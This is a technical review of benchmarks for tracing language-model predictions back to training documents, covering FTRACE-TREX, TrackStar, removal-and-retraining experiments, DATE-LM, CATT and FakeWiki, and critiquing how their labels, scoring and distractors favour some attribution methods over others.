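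The average effect was 9.1 points across 25 BERT models and 16.6 points for a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves. In the BERT models, it was about 50 points for "genre" and "member of" but nearly zero for citizenship. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text had an effect of only 3.7 points, although even an extra comma disqualified a match. Untrained models had effects of up to 3.6 points in either direction on the first measure, so small values may be noise. The estimates also assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the predictions, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they can't test this.

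These results suggest that documents about other subjects can help cause a prediction. There is some sign of this in more recent models too. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered wrongly, only 7.1% of the passages that TrackStar retrieved supported the answer, but many more partly matched one of the names. Chang and colleagues think this suggests that the model often guesses from partial information.

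### Is a same-answer document an error?

There is a good case for counting such a document as an error. A person who wants to check an assertion about Mammootty learns nothing from a page about another actor. A method that returns the same page for every Malayalam speaker hasn't traced a particular fact. If thousands of pages strengthen the model's tendency to answer "English", a high score for any one of them could be noise.

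The opposing argument is that these documents may have caused the model's answers. If BERT answered "French" because Jean is a French name, then documents about other people called Jean caused that answer. A sentence about Jean Marais's native language would be good evidence for the fact but a poor explanation of the model's answer. Wrong answers, such as "English" for Présent, may have no supporting document.

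Elazar and colleagues consider an educated guess reasonable when the training text doesn't contain the fact, such as guessing that the physicist Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name is Italian. When the text does contain the fact, they consider reliance on such associations a failure to generalise. An attribution method that correctly reports the model's failure would still lose points on a benchmark that accepts only documents stating the fact.

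Both sides can be partly right about the same answer. The log-probability of an answer $y$, given a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, splits into two parts:

$$\log P(y\mid s,r)=\log P(y\mid r)+\log\frac{P(y\mid s,r)}{P(y\mid r)}$$

The rise in the right answer's log-probability has two parts: the prior, which can be estimated by hiding the subject as Cao and colleagues did, and what the subject adds. Suppose a model starts out giving each of 21,000 words the same probability and ends up giving the right answer 90%, a rise of 9.8 in log-probability. If the answer is "English" and the model would give it 30% without knowing the subject, the prior accounts for 8.7 of the rise and the subject for 1.1, or 11%. If the answer is "Malayalam" and its prior is 0.1%, the subject accounts for 6.8, or 69%.

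Labels that require the right subject therefore fit rare answers much better than common ones. The more shared answers a benchmark has, the more it will penalise a method that measures influence accurately. BM25 avoids this penalty because it doesn't measure influence.

One way to separate the two parts would be to use only the gradient of the second. A document that raises the probability of "English" equally with and without the subject would then score about zero. Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues did this. TrackStar's correction for directions common to all the queries may have a similar effect on frequent answers, but that effect would depend on which other queries are in the set. Measuring whether training on a document raises the answer's probability is not enough to distinguish the two parts, because a document that strengthens only the prior would raise it too.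 Researchers would also have to check whether the answer became more probable for other subjects.

### Names that fit more than one entity

When a query's subject has an ambiguous name, it is unclear which documents are about that subject. For the query "Victoria Park is located in the following country:", the TrackStar set has the answer "Australia". The model answered "United Kingdom", and TrackStar's top passage for that answer describes the Victoria Park in east London. The answer and the passage are both correct for that park, but the benchmark counts the answer as wrong.

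The prompt "City is located in the following country:" is worse, because most readers wouldn't recognise "City" as a name. The listed answer is Finland, but the model answered "United States". TrackStar's top passage begins "Many city is located in Louisiana State" and is about a town called Many. The entailment model classified the passage as supporting the model's answer.

One of the two tools Chang and colleagues use to reduce naming problems is a list of aliases for each entity, so that "USA" and "United States" count as the same answer. Without aliases, the benchmark would mark correct answers wrong and miss many supporting sentences. But each alias also adds a chance of an accidental match, especially if it is short. Chang and colleagues remove aliases of fewer than three characters, which excludes "US" and "UK".

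The second tool is the entity identifier, a code that distinguishes one Victoria Park from another in the knowledge base. Identifiers let Chang and colleagues find and remove facts with several correct objects. They also keep the labels on the T-REx sentences mostly correct. For example, a sentence about the London park is correctly labeled a distractor for the query about the Australian park, because T-REx doesn't link the abstract it comes from to the Australian fact.

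But the model receives only the name, not the identifier, and C4 passages don't have identifiers either. A passage about a different Victoria Park in Australia would probably pass the entailment test. The frequency counts also combine all parks with that name.

Some ambiguity is hard to see because the entities that share a name also share an answer. For the query "Lars Johansson speaks the following language:", with the answer "Swedish", TrackStar's top passage is about Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. Many people must be called Lars Johansson, and nearly all of them probably speak Swedish. The model can answer correctly without identifying which one the query refers to, and a document about any of them could appear to support the answer.

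Adding a description to the query would help, but it can give the answer away. "Victoria Park, a suburb of Perth" identifies the place but nearly reveals that it is in Australia. Poerner and colleagues avoided this by giving the model a vector for the entity, but that requires a model adapted to use such vectors, and 6% of LAMA's questions had no vector available.

Builders could also remove every subject that shares its name with another entity in the knowledge base. This would deal with Victoria Park and "City", but it would remove most people with common names. The remaining subjects would have rarer names, which BM25 finds more easily, so the filter could widen BM25's lead over gradient methods.

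## What happens when the labelled documents are removed or trained on again

The labelling rules described so far are all based on whether a document's text supports a fact. Testing whether the model learned the fact from that document requires changing the training data. If the labelled proponents taught a model that Mammootty's native language is Malayalam, a model trained without them should be less likely to answer "Malayalam", and a further training step on one of them should make that answer more likely.

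Removing the labelled documents and training on them again can give conflicting results. Removal shows whether the model needed the documents. If it could also have guessed the answer from Mammootty's name, removing them may change nothing, even though the original model did learn from them. Extra training shows how much the finished model can still learn from a document, which may be very little if the model already knows the fact.

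### One extra training step

Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without particular documents takes too much compute, so Chang and colleagues use a test they call tail-patching. They train the finished model for a single step on one retrieved document, using the pretraining settings, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The main score averages this change over the top ten documents for each query and over all 5,415 queries. The table gives the average rise in percentage points.

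| Documents | T-REx sentences, top ten | T-REx sentences, top one | C4 passages, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences | 0.52 | 0.89 | no labels |
| BM25 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.11 |

TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability about twice as much as BM25's on T-REx and two and a half times as much on C4. They also raised it more than the labelled sentences did, although those sentences are perfect retrievals by the benchmark's standard. TrackStar still led with the reworded templates. Chang and colleagues conclude that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction.

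TrackStar's lead over BM25 is just as large when only the top document counts as when the top ten do. The top-ten scores alone could look unfair to BM25, since a fact has only 2.5 labelled sentences on average and most of any top ten must be unlabelled.

The score for the labelled sentences probably depends on how popular the fact is. The average falls from 0.89 with one sentence per fact to 0.52 with up to ten, although the two should be the same if the sentences are in no particular order. One explanation is that the second average counts every sentence equally, so popular facts, which have more sentences and are usually already known to the model, pull it down.

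TrackStar's relative advantage over the labelled sentences depends on whether the model already knows the fact. On facts that the model gets right, the labelled sentences added 0.32 points and TrackStar's documents added 0.69, more than twice as much. On facts that it gets wrong, the labelled sentences added 1.10 points, more than three-quarters of the 1.42 that TrackStar's documents added. Part of TrackStar's lead therefore comes from testing on facts that the model already knows, where it has little left to learn from sentences that state them.

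TrackStar also has a built-in advantage, because the similarity of two gradients at the final checkpoint estimates the effect of one more training step from there, which is almost exactly what the test measures. This advantage doesn't guarantee a good score. The plain gradient product is the most direct version of the estimate, but its documents added only 0.35 points on T-REx, less than the labelled sentences did. TRAK's documents lowered the probability slightly.

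### Does the test reward common answers?

A document that only raises an answer's prior probability, such as the web page that keeps repeating "English", could also score well on the tail-patch test. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not limit what else a document changes in the model.

The choice of scale may add to the problem. If a training step raises the log-odds of an answer by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by roughly

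$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

With $\delta=0.1$, an answer with a probability of 50% gains about 2.5 percentage points, while one at 1% gains about 0.1. The average therefore depends mostly on queries where the answer has an intermediate probability. A common answer often has a high prior, so a document that only strengthens the prior can get noticeable credit, whereas it would get almost none for the same push towards a rare answer.

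Chang and colleagues allow each frequency group at most 25 facts with the same relation and answer. This stops facts with the answer "English" from dominating the average, but it doesn't stop a document from being credited for making "Swedish" a more likely answer for every person in the facts.

Chang and colleagues also offer some evidence that documents with broad effects don't dominate the results. Dividing gradients by their length favours documents that affect the query more than they affect the model overall, and it raised the tail-patch score on T-REx from 0.35 to 0.65. If broad effects were the main source of credit, the score should have fallen. Correcting for directions common to all the queries also raised the score, from 0.87 to 0.90. But those directions mostly reflect the templates, and only some of the queries share the answer "Swedish", so neither result shows how much credit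 comes from shared answers. To show that, they would have to report how the same training steps change the answer's probability for other subjects.

### Removing documents and retraining

The removal test needs a model small enough to train many times. Park and colleagues ran it on FTRACE-TREX in 2023 with the small mT5 model from their retrieval test. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and made three reduced training sets. The first left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, 17,914 in total because the lists overlap. The second left out BM25's top 500 for each fact, 18,146 in total. The third left out all 10,780 labelled proponents of the 50 facts.

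They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again, eight times on each set. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34% without TRAK's examples, 10% without BM25's, and 12% without the labelled proponents. TRAK was better than BM25 at finding the examples the model's accuracy depended on, even though BM25 had been far better at finding labelled proponents. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low MRR was an artifact of the benchmark. They proposed separating fact tracing (finding sources that support a statement) from behaviour tracing (finding the sources that caused the model to make it).

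This comparison has two weaknesses. The removed sets differ in size. Park and colleagues also measured every drop from 100%, because they chose facts that the original model answered correctly, but a model retrained on the full data with a different random seed would have missed some of those facts too.

### The 2026 repetition

Yu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with fixes for both problems. They used the same kind of model and again drew 50 facts that it had learned in fine-tuning. The model also had to answer correctly on each fact halfway through training, which excludes lucky answers at the end. These facts have 11,522 labelled proponents, or about 230 per fact, compared with the benchmark's average of 83, so the sample must include some very well documented facts.

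For each method, Yu and colleagues removed exactly 11,522 of the 1.56 million training examples, taking each fact's next-ranked example in turn. They compared the retrained models with control models retrained on all the examples. The controls answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, and between 80% and 92% individually, so a new random seed alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points. In the earlier experiment, the seed's effect can't have been much more than 10 points, since removing BM25's examples lowered accuracy by only 10 in total. But it could account for most of the drops that Park and colleagues measured for BM25 and for the labelled proponents.

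The methods included EK-FAC, which corrects gradients with an estimate of the loss's curvature. Yu and colleagues ran each gradient method as published and again with log-odds gradients, which don't shrink when the model is confident. The table shows the results in percentage points, with one standard error over retraining runs.

| Examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Share of labelled proponents removed | Drop on other facts in the same relations |
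|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled proponents | 9 ± 3 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 15 ± 5 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Gradient product, published form | 7 ± 3 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient product, log-odds | 22 ± 3 | 17% | 8.4 |
| TRAK, published form | 8 ± 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 ± 4 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, published form | 30 ± 2 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 ± 2 | 27% | 15.3 |

EK-FAC's drop rises to 46 points if only the ten highest token scores in each example count.

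Models retrained without any of the labelled proponents still answered roughly 77% of the questions correctly. Removing the documents selected by the log-odds version of EK-FAC did about five times as much damage, even though it left nearly three quarters of the labelled proponents in place. Yu and colleagues conclude that the documents that matter for the retrained model are mostly not the labelled ones.

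The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. BM25 and the labelled proponents differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 6, so the gap may be due to chance. Their results come from three retraining runs each, while the others come from eight. The standard errors also don't account for variation in which facts were chosen. With 50 facts, a drop of 9 points amounts to four or five wrong answers.

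TRAK's published form did no better here than the labels, although it had clearly performed best in 2023. Yu and colleagues computed its scores from one model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten. The two experiments also removed different numbers of examples and scored different words. The 2023 result therefore depended partly on the set-up, even though other gradient methods have since produced larger drops than those reported in 2023.

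### Why removing the labelled proponents does so little

There are at least four possible explanations: the model knew the facts from pretraining, the benchmark missed some supporting documents, the model inferred the facts from related ones, or it guessed common answers. All four can be true at once, and different explanations can apply to different facts.

mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia before fine-tuning. Both removal experiments counted a fact as new if the pretrained model's first guess was wrong, whereas Akyürek and colleagues required the right answer to be missing from its top three guesses. A fact would therefore pass the looser test even if the pretrained model ranked the right answer second. Fine-tuning might then only have to teach the model what kind of answer a question calls for, in which case removing every example that states the fact would do little harm.

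The EK-FAC result rules out the strongest version of this idea, in which the models could state the facts whatever the fine-tuning data contained. With 0.7% of the examples removed, the models lost about half of the answers that the control group could give. A weaker version is still possible, because the removed examples may have been the ones that helped the models express facts they had already partly learned.

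In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. They tested it on 500 facts in Persian, each with the correct answer and four plausible wrong ones.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
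| None | 26.0% |
| Full text | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 40.0% |
| Without sentences that name the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Training on the full text added 20.6 points. Sentences that name both the subject and the object account for about a third of this gain, and sentences that name only the subject account for slightly more than a third. The model still gained the remaining 6.4 points when the Persian text didn't mention the subject, so they must come from the English training or from guessing. The English training probably contributed, because after training on Persian text without these mentions, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the facts it could answer in English and 24.4% of those it couldn't. Before the Persian training, these figures were much closer, at 27.5% and 24.1%.

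mT5 didn't have to carry its knowledge into a new language and script, so pretraining could well explain more of the result on FTRACE-TREX than it does here.

BM25 also finds unlabelled sentences with the right names, so if the benchmark had overlooked many sentences that state the facts, removing BM25's examples should lower accuracy much more than removing the labelled ones. It did lower accuracy more, but the models still answered about 71% of the questions. This makes unlabelled sentences that name both entities unlikely to be the main explanation.

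Removing BM25's set isn't a perfect test, though, because it left 24% of the average fact's labelled proponents in the training data, and a few of those may be enough to teach a fact. BM25 could also miss sentences that use a different name for the subject.

A model may be able to infer a fact from related ones. In an example from Park and colleagues, a model reads that the largest pyramid is in Giza and, elsewhere, that Giza is in Egypt. It could then say which country has the largest pyramid, although neither sentence would be a labelled proponent. A TrackStar retrieval reported by Chang and colleagues shows a similar connection. For the fact that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam.

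If inference matters, removing every document that mentions the subject should do more harm than removing only those that also mention the answer. This happened in the Persian experiment. Oji and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that a document can name the subject in one sentence and the answer in the next. That can't explain the result on FTRACE-TREX, where the training examples are single sentences.

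Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found the same pattern with whole documents. They took early checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, and picked facts the model had just learned. They then repeated the latest stretch of training with some documents replaced by unrelated ones. Replacing every document that mentioned both entities in a fact reduced learning, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

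Some of the learning must therefore have depended on documents that name only one of the two entities. But Nadkarni and colleagues did not change the earlier training data, so the model may already have seen documents that name both. Removing every mention of either entity also meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents. This removed documents the model could have used to infer the answer, but also every document that contains a common answer such as "France", so the experiment can't show whether the model inferred its answers or guessed them.

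If the model relies on examples about other subjects with the same answer, removing those examples should also lower accuracy on other facts. Yu and colleagues tested this on 5,797 other facts in the same relations as the 50 facts they studied. Removing the examples chosen by the log-odds version of EK-FAC lowered accuracy on these other facts by 15.3 points, while removing the labelled proponents lowered it by only 1.1. On 2,590 facts in unrelated relations, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points. Gradient methods evidently find examples that teach a relation's usual answers as well as examples about a particular subject.

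The drop on the 50 facts was still about three times as large, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that much of the effect is specific to those facts. This comparison may overstate that. If the removed examples all have the answer "French", the harm should mainly affect questions about other people who speak French, and averaging over every native-language question would dilute it. Yu and colleagues don't separately report the drop for facts with the same relation and the same answer, which is the comparison that matters.

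A few more retraining runs could help separate these explanations. One set of models could train without any example that names the subjects of the 50 facts. If they still answered most of the questions correctly, that would largely rule out missing labels and inferences about the subject. A second set could train with the same number of examples removed, but these would be examples that contain the right answers and concern other subjects. If accuracy on the 50 facts then fell sharply, and fell just as much on other facts with the same answers, most of the effect would come from shared answers.

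## Benchmarks that control wording, repetition and distractors

With real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model learned an answer from the labelled documents, had already learned it elsewhere, or guessed it from a name. Several research groups have therefore built benchmarks around invented or altered facts, which the model can learn only from documents the researchers supply. The researchers can then change one property of those documents, such as the wording, and measure the effect on each method's score, but most of these benchmarks change several properties at once.

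### Invented entities paired at random

Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-SYNTH alongside FTRACE-TREX. It has 5,000 invented entities, each named only by a number that can be written in four ways, so the fourth entity can appear as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". They linked these entities at random with 37 relations from T-REx, and phrased each relation in several ways. One query is "entity-3300 was written in ___", with the answer "entity-CMXCVII". A training example that supports this fact could use the names "MMMCCC-entity" and "997-entity" instead. A model can learn that these names refer to the same two entities, which BM25 can't do.

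TracIn reached an MRR of 100 on this benchmark and BM25 reached 87.69, the reverse of their order on FTRACE-TREX. BM25's score is high probably because each fact has at least 62 training examples. If each name takes a random form and BM25 treats it as a single word, one example in 16 has both names in the same forms as the query, so about four of 62 would match exactly.

Akyürek and colleagues report that attribution methods are more competitive on FTRACE-SYNTH, especially when the wording varies. The four forms therefore probably explain part of the reversal, but the random pairing changes much more than the wording.

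FTRACE-SYNTH removes common answers. Each entity is the answer to exactly one of the 5,000 queried facts, whereas an answer in FTRACE-TREX is correct for 14 queries on average. In the training examples, the average number of facts per object is almost the same in the two benchmarks (10 and 11), but FTRACE-SYNTH spreads its facts evenly across objects. A relation has about 1,350 facts and 5,000 possible answers, so its most common answer should be right for only three or four facts, or about 0.3%. In LAMA, the figure is 22%. TracIn's tendency to retrieve examples with the right answer therefore hurts its results much less here, because each answer belongs to only about ten facts.

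Differences in popularity also disappear, because all the entities appear in about the same number of facts and all the facts have about the same number of examples. On a shortlist with 300 distractors, a random ranking would have an MRR of about 0.37 for a fact with 62 proponents. Chance would raise the score this much for nearly every query here, whereas in FTRACE-TREX a few famous facts probably account for most of the proponents.

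Cardinality no longer differs between relations, because the relation names no longer restrict which entities go together. If Akyürek and colleagues drew the facts independently, roughly a quarter of them would have the same subject and relation as another fact but a different object. The proportion would be the same for "capital of" and "occupation".

Finally, the pretrained model can't already know the facts, infer them from related ones, or guess them from how a name sounds. TracIn's win could therefore come from the varied wording, the even spread of answers, the lack of prior knowledge, or some combination.

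### Real facts with altered answers

*DATE-LM* keeps real names and sentences but changes some of the answers. Its facts come from ROME, a project on editing the facts that language models store. The test uses 20 answer entities, such as Italy. For each entity, it replaces the true answer with the same false one in half of the training examples and leaves the other half unchanged. For example, the prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", about an Italian cheese, has the answer "Canada" instead of "Italy".

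The introduction of *DATE-LM* describes this as paraphrasing to break the overlap in wording, but the paper's procedure replaces answers and does not reword sentences.

The queries come from facts that are not in the training set. One is "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", to which the model wrongly answers "Canada". Unless the source data repeats this fact, no training example gives Ferrero's place of death, true or altered. The labelled proponents must therefore be examples about other subjects whose answer also changed from Italy to Canada, such as the one about the cheese. The retraining test supports this interpretation, because it removes documents for each answer entity rather than for each subject.

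These labels favour methods that match answers. In FTRACE-TREX, an example about another subject with the same answer is a distractor, but here it can be a proponent. The most similar distractors are the unaltered examples, which have the same kinds of subjects and prompts but the answer "Italy". Training on "Italy" lowers the probability of "Canada", as with "actor" and "comedian", so a gradient method should rank the unaltered examples near the bottom. BM25 loses its main advantage because the subject's name probably appears in none of the proponents, which leaves only the answer and the wording of the relation to match.

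The labels are reasonable for this task, because the altered examples trained the model to replace Italy with Canada, which led it to output that Ferrero died in Canada. But the test measures how well a method traces this learned substitution, not how well it finds the document that states a particular fact.

The table compares the MRR scores with those from *DATE-LM*'s own run on the FTRACE data, in which the supporting examples state the queried fact.

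| Test and model | BM25 | Representations | Gradient similarity | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers, Pythia 1B | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.836 | 0.768 |
| Altered answers, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 0.786 |
| Altered answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.826 | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.303 |
| FTRACE, Pythia 1B | 0.680 | 0.231 | 0.350 | 0.111 |
| FTRACE, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.797 | 0.547 | 0.265 | 0.032 |
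| FTRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.010 |

Gradient similarity overtakes BM25 because its score rises. Its average over the three models is 0.360 on FTRACE and 0.882 with altered answers, while BM25's hardly changes (0.776 and 0.760). If the altered answers affected the scores mainly by making word matching harder, BM25's score should have fallen. Harder word matching may have lowered it while the larger number of proponents per query, about 62 compared with ten, raised it again. The representation method also overtakes BM25 on all three models, so the reversal isn't specific to gradients.

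There are few queries. The held-out set has about 275 facts, and Pythia gave the planted wrong answer to 9.1% of them, or about 25. *DATE-LM* keeps only the queries on which the model gave that answer in all five runs, so the final number may be lower. Since the selection depends on the model, each model has its own set of queries. *DATE-LM* selects its factual queries in a similar way, which probably explains why BM25's score on FTRACE also changes from model to model.

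*DATE-LM* also removed each method's ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the models. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the planted answer to 1.0% of queries when gradient similarity had chosen the removed examples, and to 27.3% when BM25 had chosen them. For Pythia, the rates were 12.7% and 17.9%, a difference of about one query. The results include no model retrained on the full data, so they don't show how much of each drop in the rate comes from retraining alone.

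### Repeating a fact in more documents

CATT, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of invented functions, comes closer to changing one property at a time. The functions and the values they return have new names. A language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets, each between 109 and 170 words. The queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", with inputs from 1 to 100. The documents never use inputs in that range or the phrase "the output of".

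The table shows Recall@N for 50 functions as N, the number of documents about each one, rises from 1 to 50.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
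| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that redundancy makes attribution worse. This holds for TRAK and EK-FAC, but the other gradient methods in the table did badly even with one document per function. TRAK's loss of recall also depends heavily on compression. The version with 4,000 numbers, the size that TRAK's developers used, loses nearly all its recall, while the larger version still finds half the documents at N = 50. Redundancy may not be the only cause of the decline, because the model is trained on each document fewer times as N rises.

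The number of functions matters less for most methods, but EK-FAC is a large exception. With ten documents per function, its recall was 0.67 for 50 functions and 0.22 for 100.

CATT's repetition changes only one part of popularity, the number of documents that support a fact. It doesn't change how rare the names are. With 50 functions, each function's name appears in one document in 50 whatever the value of N, so BM25 gives it the same weight, $\log 50\approx 3.9$. Each function has a single fact, and every document that names the function states that fact, so no document mentions the subject without supporting the query. All the functions in a training set have the same number of documents, so the model never learns rare and common facts from the same training set.

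### Distractors that copy the query

For each document about a function, a second version of the test adds a one-line distractor such as "The output of g(42) is v", where g is another function and v is the value that the queried function returns. Each distractor ends in the answer to a query, although Yu and colleagues describe the distractors as providing no answers. The distractors average about 12 tokens, compared with about 240 to 270 for the documents. Adding them therefore changes how many candidates resemble the query in wording, how many share its answer, and how long the candidates are.

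EK-FAC's recall, averaged over the values of N, fell from 0.59 to 0.06, and TRAK's fell to almost zero. BM25 still found all the documents at N = 1 but only 89% at N = 50. One possible reason is that the distractors, like the queries, use inputs from 1 to 100. A distractor can therefore match the number in a query, which a document about the right function can't do, and BM25 gives rare numbers a high weight.

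The distractors are also part of the training data, so they change the model as well as the pool of candidates. With five or more documents per function, models trained without distractors answered every test question correctly. Those trained with distractors averaged between 78% and 99% accuracy, depending on N.

A distractor may also influence the answer, because it trains the model to produce v after "The output of", but a method gets no credit under the labels for finding it.

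### Why averaging favours short documents

Researchers can score each token of a document separately by comparing its contribution to the document's gradient with the query's gradient. The usual training loss averages over tokens, so the document's score is also an average, which favours the distractors.

Suppose a 240-token document contains a one-token answer eight times. Each of those eight tokens scores 1, and the rest score 0. A 12-token distractor contains the answer once, and that token also scores 1.

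| Score | Document | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 8/240 = 0.03 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| Sum over all tokens | 8 | 1 |
| Average of the ten highest | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The distractor has the higher average score even though it has one-eighth of the evidence. Yu and colleagues call this dilution, because the irrelevant tokens outweigh the few that matter. They propose scoring each document by its ten highest token scores.

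Their second change is to the loss. To remove the saturation factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a token, they compute the gradient of the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but log-odds gives the tokens that state a memorised answer much more weight in the document's score. Yu and colleagues still train the model with cross-entropy and change only the scoring.

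The next table shows the effect of each change on recall in the test with distractors, averaged over the values of N.

| Method | Loss | Average over all tokens | Sum over all tokens | Ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | cross-entropy | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gradient product | log-odds | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC | cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| EK-FAC | log-odds | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

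With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raises the gradient product from 0.05 to 0.85. The token scores themselves don't change, so the difference comes entirely from document length. Much of the drop that distractors seem to cause is therefore a penalty on long documents. Without distractors, the documents are all of similar length, and log-odds gradients alone raise the gradient product from 0.07 to 0.99.

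TrackStar's recall with distractors doesn't recover, and is only 0.13 when it uses log-odds gradients and the ten highest tokens. TrackStar divides by the length of the whole document's gradient, and keeping ten tokens doesn't undo this division. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar favours short documents, but they have not tested this.

Counting only the top tokens may also work partly because of how the documents are written. Each document demonstrates its function on four inputs and so gives the answer several times, whereas a distractor gives it once. With log-odds gradients, the answer is 2.9 to 6.6 times as common among the ten highest-scoring tokens as in the full text. The method could therefore be separating documents from distractors by how often they mention the answer. Distractors that repeat the answer as often as the documents do would be a harder test. Real sentences usually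 state a fact once, and in the FTRACE-TREX removal experiment, choosing the top tokens mattered much less than changing the loss.

### A task with only two answers

The second task in CATT, Rule Routings, teaches made-up rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. One rule sends luggage to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whatever its other properties. A document lists eight sorted items and then states the rule. The query describes a new item, such as a torn, heavy, unlocked valise with a red strap, and asks which queue it should go to. This task has no added distractors.

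The table gives recall averaged over the values of N, first with each method's original scoring and then with log-odds gradients and the ten highest tokens.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TracIn, scored layer by layer | 0.14 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.99 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
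| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The two changes nearly solve the task with functions, but on the task with rules, EK-FAC still finds only about half the documents and the other methods find about a third. BM25 finds them all because each rule has its own vocabulary. Words such as "strap", for example, occur only in documents about luggage.

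Shared answers are a plausible reason for the difference. Every function has its own answer, so a method that finds the tokens stating the answer has nearly found the right documents. The 50 rules, however, share two answers, and every document contains both. In one example, log-odds gradients moved the highest scores from the names of items to the words for the queues and raised a correct document from rank 1,499 to rank 12. But those words also occur in the documents about the other 49 rules, so they don't distinguish the right rule from the rest.

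The tasks also differ in that a query about a rule requires the model to work out which property matters, and the models learned this less reliably than they learned the functions. Their accuracy on rules rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50, where guessing would get 50%. Poor learning can't be the whole explanation, because EK-FAC with both changes did best (0.87) at five documents per rule, when accuracy was 76%, and worst (0.20) at 30 documents, when accuracy was 90%.

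### Articles with the answer removed

Short distractors are easy to spot, and a better test would use distractors that differ from the real documents only in the fact being traced. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) comes close to this with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. Language models wrote the articles and five short questions about each.

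Each article also has three kinds of rewritten versions. Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording. The second kind is a different text built around the answers to the questions. Both count as correct sources. The third kind, called anti-documents, looks like a correct source because it keeps the article's topic, its subject's name and much of its wording, but it deletes or changes the facts that answer the questions.

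Li and colleagues trained nine language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the texts. They then asked the models the questions in their original form and in four altered forms, such as inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. The table shows the share of answers with at least one correct source in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

| Question form | Best text-search method | Trained ranker |
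|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect question | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Li and colleagues' trained ranker is a small neural network that matches answers with their sources and can use both text embeddings and the language model's internal states. They trained it on 80% of the articles, with the anti-documents as examples of wrong sources, and tested it on the rest. Most of the text-search methods had no such training, so part of the ranker's lead may come from training on this kind of distractor. The main results also don't show how often each method wrongly picks an anti-document, because they don't separate those mistakes from others.

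The altered questions change the model's answers as well as the wording of the query. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding method that uses only the answer found a correct source 4.3% of the time with the original questions and 37.3% of the time when content words were replaced. Obscuring a question should not make its answer easier to trace, so the model probably gave longer answers to the strange wording, giving the search more text to match.

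The labels are also a problem because Li and colleagues appear to have included the anti-documents in the models' training text. If a model repeats a changed fact, the true source is the anti-document, but the benchmark still counts only the original article and its faithful versions as correct.

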